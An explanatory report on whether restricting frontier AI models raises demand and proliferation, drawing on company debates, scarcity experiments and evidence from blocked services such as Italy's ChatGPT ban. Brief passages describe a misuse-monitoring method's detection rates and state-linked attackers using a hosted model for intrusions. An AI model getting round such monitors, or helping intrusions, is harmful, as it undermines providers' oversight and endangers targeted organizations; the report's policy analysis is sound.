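# Does restricting access to frontier AI models raise demand for them and help them spread?

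## What the question asks and what would answer it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and the governments that regulate those companies, sometimes restrict access to them. A company may withhold a model, release it in stages, offer it only to approved users or refuse customers in certain countries. The usual aim is to keep dangerous abilities, such as hacking skill or knowledge of biological weapons, from people who would misuse them. Critics say that restriction makes a model more attractive, so people leak, steal, resell or copy it, and it spreads further than it would have if sold openly. Defenders say that restriction gains time and keeps most people out. Both sides are making claims about cause and effect, which evidence can support or undermine.

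### The dispute over unreleased models

By late 2026 the question had become pressing for the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the stronger models safely. Some people in these debates wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but outsiders have seen some of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

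On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out the company's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he called for a slower pace. In a passage that appears in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted this delay. Some news coverage merged the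 two decisions, but only the release pause withholds models that customers would otherwise have had, since the training delay concerns a model that does not exist yet.

OpenAI had taken a related step in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter monitoring and security after preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities.

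Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called for companies to release their models instead of holding them back. Amodei had proposed that a company wait before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days first. He argues mainly that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough for public release has even less reason to trust them when it builds a successor. He would still let companies take time to build filters before release, and he thinks it might be sensible for the released models to refuse advanced AI research,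 so that adversaries could not use them to build their own successors.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes, because every release requires work on filters, interfaces and legal questions, while income from today's users matters less and less to a company that hopes to reach superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of this convincing but doubted that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. Anthropic agrees with Patel on one point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills.

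The two men argue mainly about safety and about who should hold power over AI. Neither bases his case on how holding a model back affects demand for it, but both proposals depend on that effect. Anthropic's pause protects people only to the extent that would-be misusers cannot get a comparable ability elsewhere in the meantime. Nolan reports that the company has also tightened its security to make its models harder to steal. Patel's rule would give many more people access to the strongest models, including some who would try to copy them. If restriction greatly increases efforts to get around it, that is an argument for Patel's rule that he did not make. If it mostly keeps people out, his rule has a drawback that he has to weigh.

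### What a company restricts, and how

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars and pointed out that running a finished one is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one, so it matters a great deal who has the weights.

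Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these models from open-source models, whose makers also publish the training data and code, and from models such as Claude and GPT, which outsiders can use only through the provider's own service. His list of important open-weight releases includes three from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. A person whom an American provider turns away may find one of these a good enough substitute for their purpose.

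With hosted access, users send requests to a model on the provider's servers, and the provider can monitor them and cut them off. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic monitors them. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, of what kind, and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. Dangerous people can still use a hosted model. In 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organizations before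 Anthropic disrupted the campaign. A provider cannot do this when attackers run a copy of the weights on their own machines.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the ways of releasing a model along a scale from closed to open:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model and outsiders may not know that it exists;
- staged release, in steps over time, to more users or in larger versions;
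- hosted access through a simple interface such as a chat window;
- access through a programming interface (API), which lets customers build the model into their own software and sometimes adapt it, while the weights still stay with the provider;
- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with the training data and code as well.

A provider can separately choose to restrict who uses a model at several points on this scale. With gated access, it admits only applicants it has approved. With a regional block, it refuses to serve users or companies from certain countries. A provider can also combine gating with staging to create a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

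Gating is much stronger when the provider hosts the model, because it can withdraw a user's access at any time. Once approved users have downloaded the weights, the provider can only ask them not to share the files. Solaiman calls this kind of gating unreliable, though she thinks it still hinders sharing. Meta gated LLaMA this way in February 2023, and within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

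### Four claims about restriction

The charge that restriction backfires combines at least four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

The boldest claim is that restricting a model makes people want it more, which is called an allure effect. The cleanest test would be to describe the same model to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one of them that it is off limits, and compare how much each group wants it. Outside an experiment, the evidence would have to be interest from people who had not wanted the model before, beyond what news of its abilities would have caused anyway. An allure effect would mean that more people wanted the model at the old price. High prices for illicit access do not show this, because prices also rise when supply shrinks and desire stays the same.

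Displacement occurs when existing demand that a restriction leaves unmet moves to another route or product. Someone who paid for Claude last month, lost access because of a regional block and now buys it through a reseller wants the model as much as before. So does someone who switches to Kimi K3. A researcher could test for displacement by following the same users before and after the block, or by checking whether use fell in one place as it rose by a matching amount in another. Displacement can defeat the purpose of a restriction, since people get what the provider meant to deny them, but it cannot by itself raise use above what open sale would have produced.

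Another claim is that restriction makes leaking and theft more rewarding. If anyone can rent a model cheaply, a stolen copy adds only freedom from monitoring and the chance to remove the safeguards, whereas a stolen copy of a model nobody can rent is worth everything the model can do. Yet restriction may also reduce the opportunities for leaks and theft, because fewer people have accounts to share or files to pass on. Evidence for the claim would therefore be a higher rate of attempted theft, or higher offers for stolen weights, for restricted models than for hosted models of similar ability on general sale. Thefts alone would show little, because attempts may increase for other reasons. Anderljung and colleagues expected well-resourced adversaries to try harder to steal models as they became more strategically useful and more difficult to produce, and both of those changes would happen without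 any restriction on customers.

Finally, critics say that restriction drives rivals to build substitutes. Evidence for this would be a change in rivals' budgets, hiring or release dates after a cut-off that was larger than the change among rivals it did not affect. Such evidence is hard to interpret because AI companies copy one another constantly. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years, even when the original was available only through a programming interface. The AI company DeepMind had Gopher, which did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 within about three months by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some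 of the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these examples may not be typical, but they show that rivals can move fast even when no restriction provokes them. A restriction may also give rivals a reason to distill a model while reducing their access to the outputs they would need.

Proliferation pressure here means the effort and money that people put into obtaining a restricted capability by any route, whether leaks, theft, resale, copying or independent development. It can rise because people want the model more or simply because the easy route has closed.

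Critics often point to a gray market, meaning trade in access or goods outside the channels that the seller or the law permits. For example, a reseller might open accounts in a permitted country and sell their use to customers in a blocked one. Such a market needs only some people who want the model, a seller who refuses them and a middleman who can reach both, so its existence proves none of the four claims. It does not establish an allure effect, because the buyers may have wanted the model just as much before the block. It does not establish displacement unless the buyers are shown to be former or would-be ordinary customers. Some may have come because resellers using stolen cards or shared accounts undercut the official price, which can happen without a block. Resold accounts are not evidence that the model was stolen, because reselling them moves no weights. And a well-supplied gray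 market may weaken demand for a home-grown substitute, because its customers can already use the original.

### Compared with what?

All four claims are about what the restriction changed, so testing any of them requires estimating what would have happened without it. Comparing the months before and after the restriction is a poor way to do this when demand is already growing. If the number of people seeking access had been rising by 20% a month and rose by 15% in the month after a block, the comparison would show an increase, although the block had probably reduced demand. A comparison group, such as users in a country the block did not cover, gives a better estimate.

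Capability also distorts the comparison. Companies tend to restrict the models they consider most powerful, and powerful models attract customers, thieves and imitators however a company releases them. Interest in Anthropic's unreleased model after the Riemann proof would reflect the model's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it would not directly show an allure effect. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, but investors were responding to a long essay with many proposals, and a share price does not measure how many people want to use a model.

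The answer also depends on what the restriction is compared with. Without its release pause, Anthropic would presumably have sold hosted access with weaker filters and kept the weights on its own servers. Publishing the weights would be a far larger step, and a restriction can look pointless compared with one of these alternatives and valuable compared with the other. Timing also matters. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a dangerous model to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. Everyone eventually learns of the flaw, but the secrecy is still worthwhile if the company fixes it first.

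### When restriction would raise use

A little algebra shows how strong an allure effect has to be before it outweighs the people a restriction keeps out. Suppose *N* people would use a model if anyone could. The restriction raises the number who want it by a fraction *a*, to *N*(1 + *a*), and stops a share *b* of them. The number who use it is then *N*(1 + *a*)(1 − *b*). This exceeds *N* only when

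(1 + *a*)(1 − *b*) > 1, that is, when *a* > *b*/(1 − *b*).

If the restriction stops nine people in ten, *b* is 0.9 and *a* must exceed 9, so the number of people who want the model must grow to more than ten times its original size. If it stops only one in five, *b* is 0.2 and that number must grow by more than a quarter.

| Share of would-be users stopped (*b*) | Number wanting the model must grow by more than |
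|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% (to twice as many) |
| 80% | 400% (to five times as many) |
| 90% | 900% (to ten times as many) |
| 99% | 9,900% (to a hundred times as many) |

A modest allure effect could thus make a leaky restriction counterproductive, while a tight one could still reduce use despite almost any plausible increase in desire. People who reach the model through a reseller count as people the restriction failed to stop, so a gray market lowers *b* and does not change *a*. When *a* is zero, resale cannot lift use above *N*. The calculation assumes that the restriction stops newcomers as often as everyone else. People drawn in by curiosity probably give up sooner, which would make the true threshold somewhat higher.

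The count changes if blocked users can switch to a substitute. Suppose a block stops 900 people out of 1,000, and 600 of those find an open-weight model that does the same job. If the concern is the capability rather than the particular product, the restriction has stopped only 300 people, and the threshold for *a* falls from 900% to about 43%. If the block also caused a rival to publish a free model, these figures understate the spread, because a free model may reach people who would never have paid for the original.

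A more serious limit is that the condition counts all users equally, when the people who get past a restriction may be the most dangerous ones. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 would-be users intend serious harm. A restriction stops 90% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the dangerous ones, who have more money, skill or patience. If the number of people who want the model also rises by half in both groups, total use falls from 1,000 to about 160, but the number of dangerous users rises from 10 to 12. Careful identity checks could produce the opposite pattern. The condition should therefore be applied to each group separately, because a fall in total use does not guarantee a fall in harm.

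The other limit is that *b* can fall suddenly. A company may keep out 99% of would-be users for months, until a copy of the weights leaks and people begin sharing the file. Computing power then becomes the main barrier. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that frontier models seldom ran on consumer hardware, so most people could not run a leaked model on their own computers, but a criminal group or a government could rent or buy the machines. For users like these, *b* may fall close to zero, and then even a slight allure effect leaves more of them with the model than open sale would have, with no provider monitoring its use. In that case, the restriction has only delayed their access until the leak. It is less clear whether the leak itself counts against the restriction, because thieves could also try to steal the weights of a hosted model on general sale from the company's servers.

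## Experiments on forbidden and scarce goods

Whether restricting a model can increase its use depends partly on how many more people want it because of the restriction. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied similar effects with cookies, films, video games and library books. Their results give a rough idea of how large an allure effect could be and whom it would affect.

### Why people might want what they cannot have

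Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is threatening or removing one of their freedoms want it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. He called this reactance. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) describes it as an unpleasant emotional state that motivates people to restore what they have lost. The theory applies only to people who felt they had the freedom to begin with. It fits well for a programmer who uses Claude every day and loses it to a regional block. It gives less reason to expect a response from someone who never expected to use an unreleased model, because that person has lost nothing.

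Timothy Brock's commodity theory, from 1968, holds that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable", even if no one has lost a freedom. Brock counted as a commodity any useful thing that one person can pass to another. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, use his theory to explain scarcity effects in general. They consider reactance most applicable when regulation or some other outside constraint, rather than ordinary supply and demand, keeps people from a product. A government order that cuts off foreign customers fits that description better than a product selling out.

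When a company that knows its model well refuses to sell it, people may also reasonably conclude that the model is unusually capable. Critics who accuse AI companies of marketing by scarcity have this inference in mind. Similarly, Carmon, Steinhart and Trope report in *Scary Health Warnings Can Boost Sales* that a warning label can make a product more appealing if some time passes before the customer decides. Customers take the warning as a sign that the seller is honest, and they remember that impression longer than the danger.

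### Scarce cookies and limited editions

Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, tested commodity theory with a jar of cookies. They recruited 146 female psychology students at the University of North Carolina and analyzed data from 134. Each student sat in front of a jar that held either two cookies or ten, tasted one and rated it. In some groups, a second experimenter came in before the tasting and swapped the jar for a fuller or emptier one. He said either that his own subjects had eaten more or fewer cookies than expected, or that he had mixed up the jars.

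The students rated how much they would like to eat more cookies, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all). Those who saw two cookies throughout averaged about 4.2, and those who saw ten averaged about 5.6. Judging by the published test statistic, the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students who watched their supply shrink from ten to two had an even stronger desire for more. They averaged about 2.6 when the supply shrank because of other people's appetite and 3.5 when it shrank because of a mix-up. None of these conditions changed how good the students thought the cookies tasted. If AI models worked the same way, withdrawing a model from its users would increase desire for it more than never releasing it would.

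But the result was fragile. Worchel and colleagues worried that students had guessed the hypothesis and played along, so they repeated four of the conditions with 66 more students and questioned them afterward. Thirteen had guessed the hypothesis. With them included, scarcity had no effect. Without them, students still liked the constantly scarce cookies more than the constantly plentiful ones, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping people because of what they report after an experiment can also distort its result.

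The experimenters also did not forbid the students anything. Worchel and colleagues suspected that limited access would have a weaker effect than a shortage, because limited access does not imply that the supply is running out. A provider that turns away customers is limiting access in this sense.

Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis pooled many such experiments, covering legal restrictions on goods such as alcohol and pornography as well as scarcity in shops. According to Barton and colleagues, it found an average correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value, equivalent to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the results varied widely between studies.

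Barton and colleagues combined 416 effects from 131 studies. Scarcity raised people's intention to buy by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, across 193 effects and 22,655 participants. The largest effect they report for limited supply, 0.69, came from studies that used advertisements. Limited supply raised purchase intentions by 0.55 for products bought for pleasure. For products bought for practical use, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.02), but that estimate is based on only ten effects and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.22. Signs that other customers were buying up the stock raised interest in these practical products by 0.41. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, also found that people are more likely to buy a product that is scarce because of high demand than one whose supply the seller has restricted.

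This is a problem for the claim that restriction makes AI models more attractive to businesses. A company that uses a model to write software is buying a tool, and a rule about who may buy it restricts supply. Most of the research also concerns imagined purchases, with 178 of the 193 purchase-intention effects coming from hypothetical studies. The other 15 averaged a similar 0.35, so the hypothetical setting does not seem to have inflated the result, but people can say they intend to buy something without spending any money.

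Pooling published studies also carries over any bias in what researchers chose to publish. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues avoided this in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021) by repeating 20 scarcity studies with samples two and a half times as large and reporting every result. Only four of the 20 produced a significant effect. The audit is only indirect evidence about forbidden goods, because many of the studies were about feeling short of money or other resources. It also drew only on papers that cited a 2012 article, so it could not have included the earlier cookie experiment.

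Two of the failed replications did involve scarce products. In one, described in FORRT's *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, a page in a catalog of replications, people chose an average of 2.92 different vegetables when the vegetables were scarce and 2.86 when they were abundant. In the other, described in FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions*, limited-quantity promotions did not make people more aggressive. Neither study measured how much people wanted the scarce product, so they cast more doubt on scarcity research in general than on the allure effect.

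### Warning labels on films and games

Age ratings and warning labels are closer to prohibition than scarcity is. The psychologist Brad Bushman contrasts the forbidden-fruit theory, that warnings make people want a product more, with the tainted-fruit theory, that warnings put them off. Bushman and Stack tested this in 1996 with 360 American college students, half of them men. The students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve fictitious television films, some with warnings about violence. The warnings made the films more attractive. A meta-analysis that Bushman published with Cantor in 2003 put the average effect of ratings and warnings at 0.25 for males and 0.003, effectively zero, for females.

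Gosselt and colleagues suspected that these results came from the test materials, which gave subjects little to go on except a glaring label. They showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the full covers of real DVDs and games, some with the official age and warning symbols and some without. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. In a 1992 American experiment by Christenson, which also used real covers, parental-advisory labels made music albums less attractive.

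It is hard to say which kind of experiment a restricted AI model resembles more. Programmers can compare models by test scores, prices and other people's experience, much as the Dutch pupils could study a whole cover. But news that a company considers its model too dangerous to sell is far more prominent than a small symbol on a box. That news is more like the information in an experiment by Simmons, who told British students that one of nine rock albums was the only one Britain had declared legally obscene. Those students ranked the album higher than a control group did.

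Warnings can reduce actual purchases. *The Effect of Graphic Warnings on Sugary-Drink Purchasing* reports that graphic labels in a cafeteria cut the share of sugary drinks among purchases from 21.4% to 18.2%, because people bought water instead. The study did not test a ban, since anyone could still buy a sugary drink.

### Banned books

Library loans are better evidence than ratings because they record what people did. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied loans in 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing hundreds of titles, many about race, gender or sexuality. They compared the 25 titles that libraries had banned most often with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as much before the bans. In the six months after a title's first ban, its loans rose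 by about 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans of the two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the difference.

The increase seems to have come from publicity. Across all 468 banned titles, the increase was only about 1.6% and barely distinguishable from chance, and the 443 titles outside the top 25 showed no detectable effect. Most of the 468 books were removed only in batches of eight or more, which drew little attention to any one title. Among the top 25, books by less experienced authors and books highly visible on Twitter each gained about 25%, while books by experienced authors gained nothing. The bans presumably introduced many readers to the lesser-known books.

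That looks more like advertising than reactance, and it suggests that restriction would do little to make Claude or ChatGPT better known, though it might do more for a model from an obscure company. In marketing experiments, Barton and colleagues similarly found that scarcity raised purchase intentions by 0.41 for unfamiliar brands and 0.21 for familiar ones.

The book bans also probably stopped only a tiny share of would-be readers, so almost any extra interest was enough to raise total loans. When a school district removes a novel, readers elsewhere in the state can still borrow it, and loans rose by 11.2% even in states without any bans. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see what happened in the libraries that removed the books, and they caution that their results do not apply to a national ban. A provider that refuses to serve a whole country is attempting something much closer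 to a national ban, and the record of blocked websites is a better guide to that.

### How the effects compare with the break-even condition

If restricting a model made 12% more people want it, as in the library figures, total use would rise only if the restriction stopped fewer than about 11% of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give a higher estimate of 34%, which assumes that a ban in one state has no effect on readers in another. The rise in states without bans makes that assumption doubtful, but even with a 34% increase, total use would rise only if the restriction stopped fewer than about a quarter of would-be users.

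Effects in standard deviations need a further step, because they describe how strongly people want something and not how many people want it. Suppose that desire for a model follows a bell curve, that people seek the model once their desire passes a certain level, and that restriction raises everyone's desire by *d* standard deviations. If a share *p* of people wanted the model to begin with, the share who want it afterward is

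Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table shows how much the number of people who want the model would grow. The figure in brackets is the share of them that the restriction would have to stop to keep total use from rising.

| Rise in desire (*d*) | If half wanted it before | If 1 in 10 wanted it before | If 1 in 100 wanted it before |
|---|---|---|---|
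| 0.31 (average for purchase intentions) | 24% (20%) | 66% (40%) | 119% (54%) |
| 0.69 (limited supply in advertisements) | 51% (34%) | 177% (64%) | 409% (80%) |
| 1.1 (two cookies against ten) | 73% (42%) | 328% (77%) | 1,000% (91%) |

When few people want a product, a small rise in average desire can greatly increase their number, because many more people fall just short of wanting it than already want it. A restriction that is easy to get around could therefore increase use of such a product, even if it made the product only modestly more appealing. But a restriction that stops 95% of would-be users would reduce use in every case in the table, including the one based on the cookie experiment.

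The table probably overstates the danger for most users. It counts everyone who wants the model as someone who will try to get it, but getting past a restriction, unlike rating a cookie, may take money, time or a willingness to break the law. It also applies effects from consumer goods in general to a product that many people use for work, and restricted supply had no measurable effect for products of that kind. However, the danger could be higher if people who want the model more strongly also try harder to get it, because the restriction would then stop fewer of them. None of these experiments measured how much effort or risk people would accept.

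### Which would-be users resemble the subjects

Among potential users, curious hobbyists are the most like the people in these experiments. Many just want to try a new model and have little at stake. Some will probably want it more because they cannot have it, especially if they used it before and lost access. But they are also likely to give up if a provider asks for identity documents or a reseller charges more than they would pay for a few hours of entertainment.

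A company that loses a model its staff rely on, by contrast, needs a replacement. It will compare the cost of getting around the block with the price and quality of the alternatives. Either choice shifts demand that the company already had.

Criminal groups and governments resemble the experiments' subjects least. A group that wants help breaking into computer networks has a practical reason to seek a capable model, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Of the mechanisms behind an allure effect, the inference that a secret model is a good one seems most likely to influence these groups. An intelligence agency might take a company's refusal to release a model as evidence that the model is worth stealing, though it could often learn as much from the company's announcements about the model's abilities.

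The experiments therefore support an allure effect most strongly among people whose extra use is least likely to do serious harm. For the most dangerous users, there is almost no evidence. If a restriction stops few of them, even a small allure effect could cancel its benefit, and experiments on students and schoolchildren cannot rule that out.

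## What people did when an online service was blocked

When a government or company blocks an online service, people who try to regain access leave traces in search engines, app stores and network statistics. These traces show roughly how much effort people will make, which the experiments on forbidden goods could not show. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 is especially relevant because it took a hosted AI model away from people who were already using it.

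### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored their access on April 28 after addressing the authority's concerns. The complaint was about privacy, so the ban gave Italians no new reason to think that ChatGPT was unusually powerful.

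The easiest way around the ban was a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that the user appears to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how much interest in VPNs the ban produced. Using a method called synthetic control, they estimated what would have happened in Italy without the ban from what happened in other European Union countries over the same period.

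On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than the estimate. Over the whole working week, they averaged 20.6 points higher. Google scales this index separately for each country and period, so the points show a sharp jump in interest but not how many Italians were searching. The ban also increased use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognize, rose by nearly 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

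The surge in searches faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky take this to mean that people soon found a way back to ChatGPT. But people who gave up would also have stopped searching, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use to tell the two groups apart.

The jump in VPN searches during Italy's ChatGPT ban is good evidence of displacement, with existing users looking for another route to the service. Nobody in Italy had needed a VPN to use ChatGPT before the ban, so searches would have risen even if the number of people who wanted ChatGPT had stayed the same or fallen somewhat. Neither VPN searches nor Tor statistics can show whether the ban also attracted new users.

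### What happened to programmers' work

If people quickly got around the ban, it should have done little lasting harm to work that depended on ChatGPT. Researchers tested this with timestamped records of code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Three papers compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries and reached different conclusions.

| Study | Programmers | Period of the ban covered | Main result |
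|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 in Italy, Austria and France | First five working days studied | Software releases fell by about half for two days among programmers who listed an organization, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | About 36,400 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No significant change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | About 88,000 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Output fell by 6.4% on average, and by 8.7% in the first week |

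The fall of a half was small in absolute terms because releases are rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers in that group published one, and the ban lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organization.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used a much larger sample and found that the effect depended on experience. For two working days, less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely than expected to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed somewhat fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that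 ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with mistakes they could not spot. They cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes in the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. Output fell during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterward. Beginners' output benefited most from having ChatGPT. Programmers in Italy also took up about 8% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although that estimate is less certain.

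Bonabi and colleagues explain the disagreement mainly by the length of the study, since software projects move through cycles that a few days cannot capture. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because their largest loss, 8.7%, was in the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The way each team measured output does not seem to explain it either. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a programmer had done anything on a given day, but they also counted actions and still found no overall loss. The two teams used different comparison countries, and one set its baseline from a single week while the other used eight. Easter came at the end of the ban's first week, which makes that week harder to compare across countries.

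Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, 2.9% lower in the second and 0.7% lower in the third, as one would expect if more and more programmers were finding ways around it. But output was 7.4% lower in the fourth week, which does not fit that explanation. Each estimate has a margin of error of several percentage points, so the pattern may be mostly noise.

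They also argue that VPNs hardly affected their results, because the loss was similar in the first week alone, when few people would have adopted one. The search data make this doubtful, since interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which can make a national ban much harder to evade for their staff than for other people.

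Programmers could also have switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still available in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. The main alternative was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed code. To see whether programmers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Some switching to Copilot would make the drop smaller in the fully supported languages, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

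All of these effects are small, as expected for a product that was four months old and often wrong. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an AI agent in 2026 would lose far more from a similar ban, and so have more reason to get around it. They would also have many more substitutes, including open-weight models such as Kimi K3 that no provider can switch off. Italy's experience therefore probably understates how much people would do to replace a blocked model today, but it is little help in predicting whether they would use a VPN or switch to a competitor.

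### China's block of Instagram

China's government blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Unlike the Italians, Chinese users could not expect the service to return, and many had little experience getting around censorship. China had blocked foreign websites for years with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall, but only about 3% of its internet users regularly paid for tools to bypass it.

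When China blocked Instagram, many of its users quickly learned to use VPNs. VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users of one online forum at times posted several new VPN tutorials a minute. The Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have used a VPN before, but downloaded one only when they lost Instagram.

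Even so, the block greatly reduced Instagram use. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to about 3,400. Those who kept posting tended to have received more likes and comments before the block. Some users may have kept posting but stopped tagging their location, in which case the true fall was smaller.

If the block did not change how many people wanted Instagram, it stopped about 47% of them from using it. If it made 12% more people want Instagram, as bans did for the most-banned library books, it must have stopped about 53% of that larger group to produce the same fall in use. We cannot tell from the data which happened, but in both cases the block kept out more people than it attracted, so any added demand was below the break-even point. The fall was substantial given that anyone with a phone could evade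 the block by downloading an app.

However, the block also undermined China's other censorship, because a VPN that reaches Instagram also reaches other sites behind the firewall. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts in the sample from mainland China rose to several times its usual level, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Hong Kong, where the firewall does not apply and interest in the protests should have been strongest, had no similar jump, so the block explains the rise better than the protests do. The new users at first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, but some soon began to discuss politics. Views of politically sensitive Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose.

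Blocking one service thus weakened the restrictions on others. In the break-even condition, it lowered *b*, the share of would-be users stopped, for websites the government had blocked long before. The same could happen with AI models. A programmer who finds a reseller to keep using Claude, as many in China have done, may be able to buy other blocked models there too. This would increase proliferation pressure even if the programmer had no particular interest in those models before.

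Such effects can fade, and the Chinese government made VPNs harder to use over the following months, but some of this one persisted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died three years later, about three times as many of the Twitter users discussing his death had joined in the week after the block as earlier sign-up rates would have predicted. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold at the time of the block, so the typical newcomer was less likely than other new users to take a lasting interest in politics, but there were enough newcomers to raise the total.

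### Free access for students in Beijing

The Instagram users looked for a way around the firewall because they had lost access to Instagram. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when they are given one. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship. They then randomly chose about two-thirds of the rest to receive a fast, reliable tool free for 18 months. It normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

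Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it. Ignored messages don't explain the low rate, because 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool did not use it regularly, so roughly 40% of those offered free access were active users.

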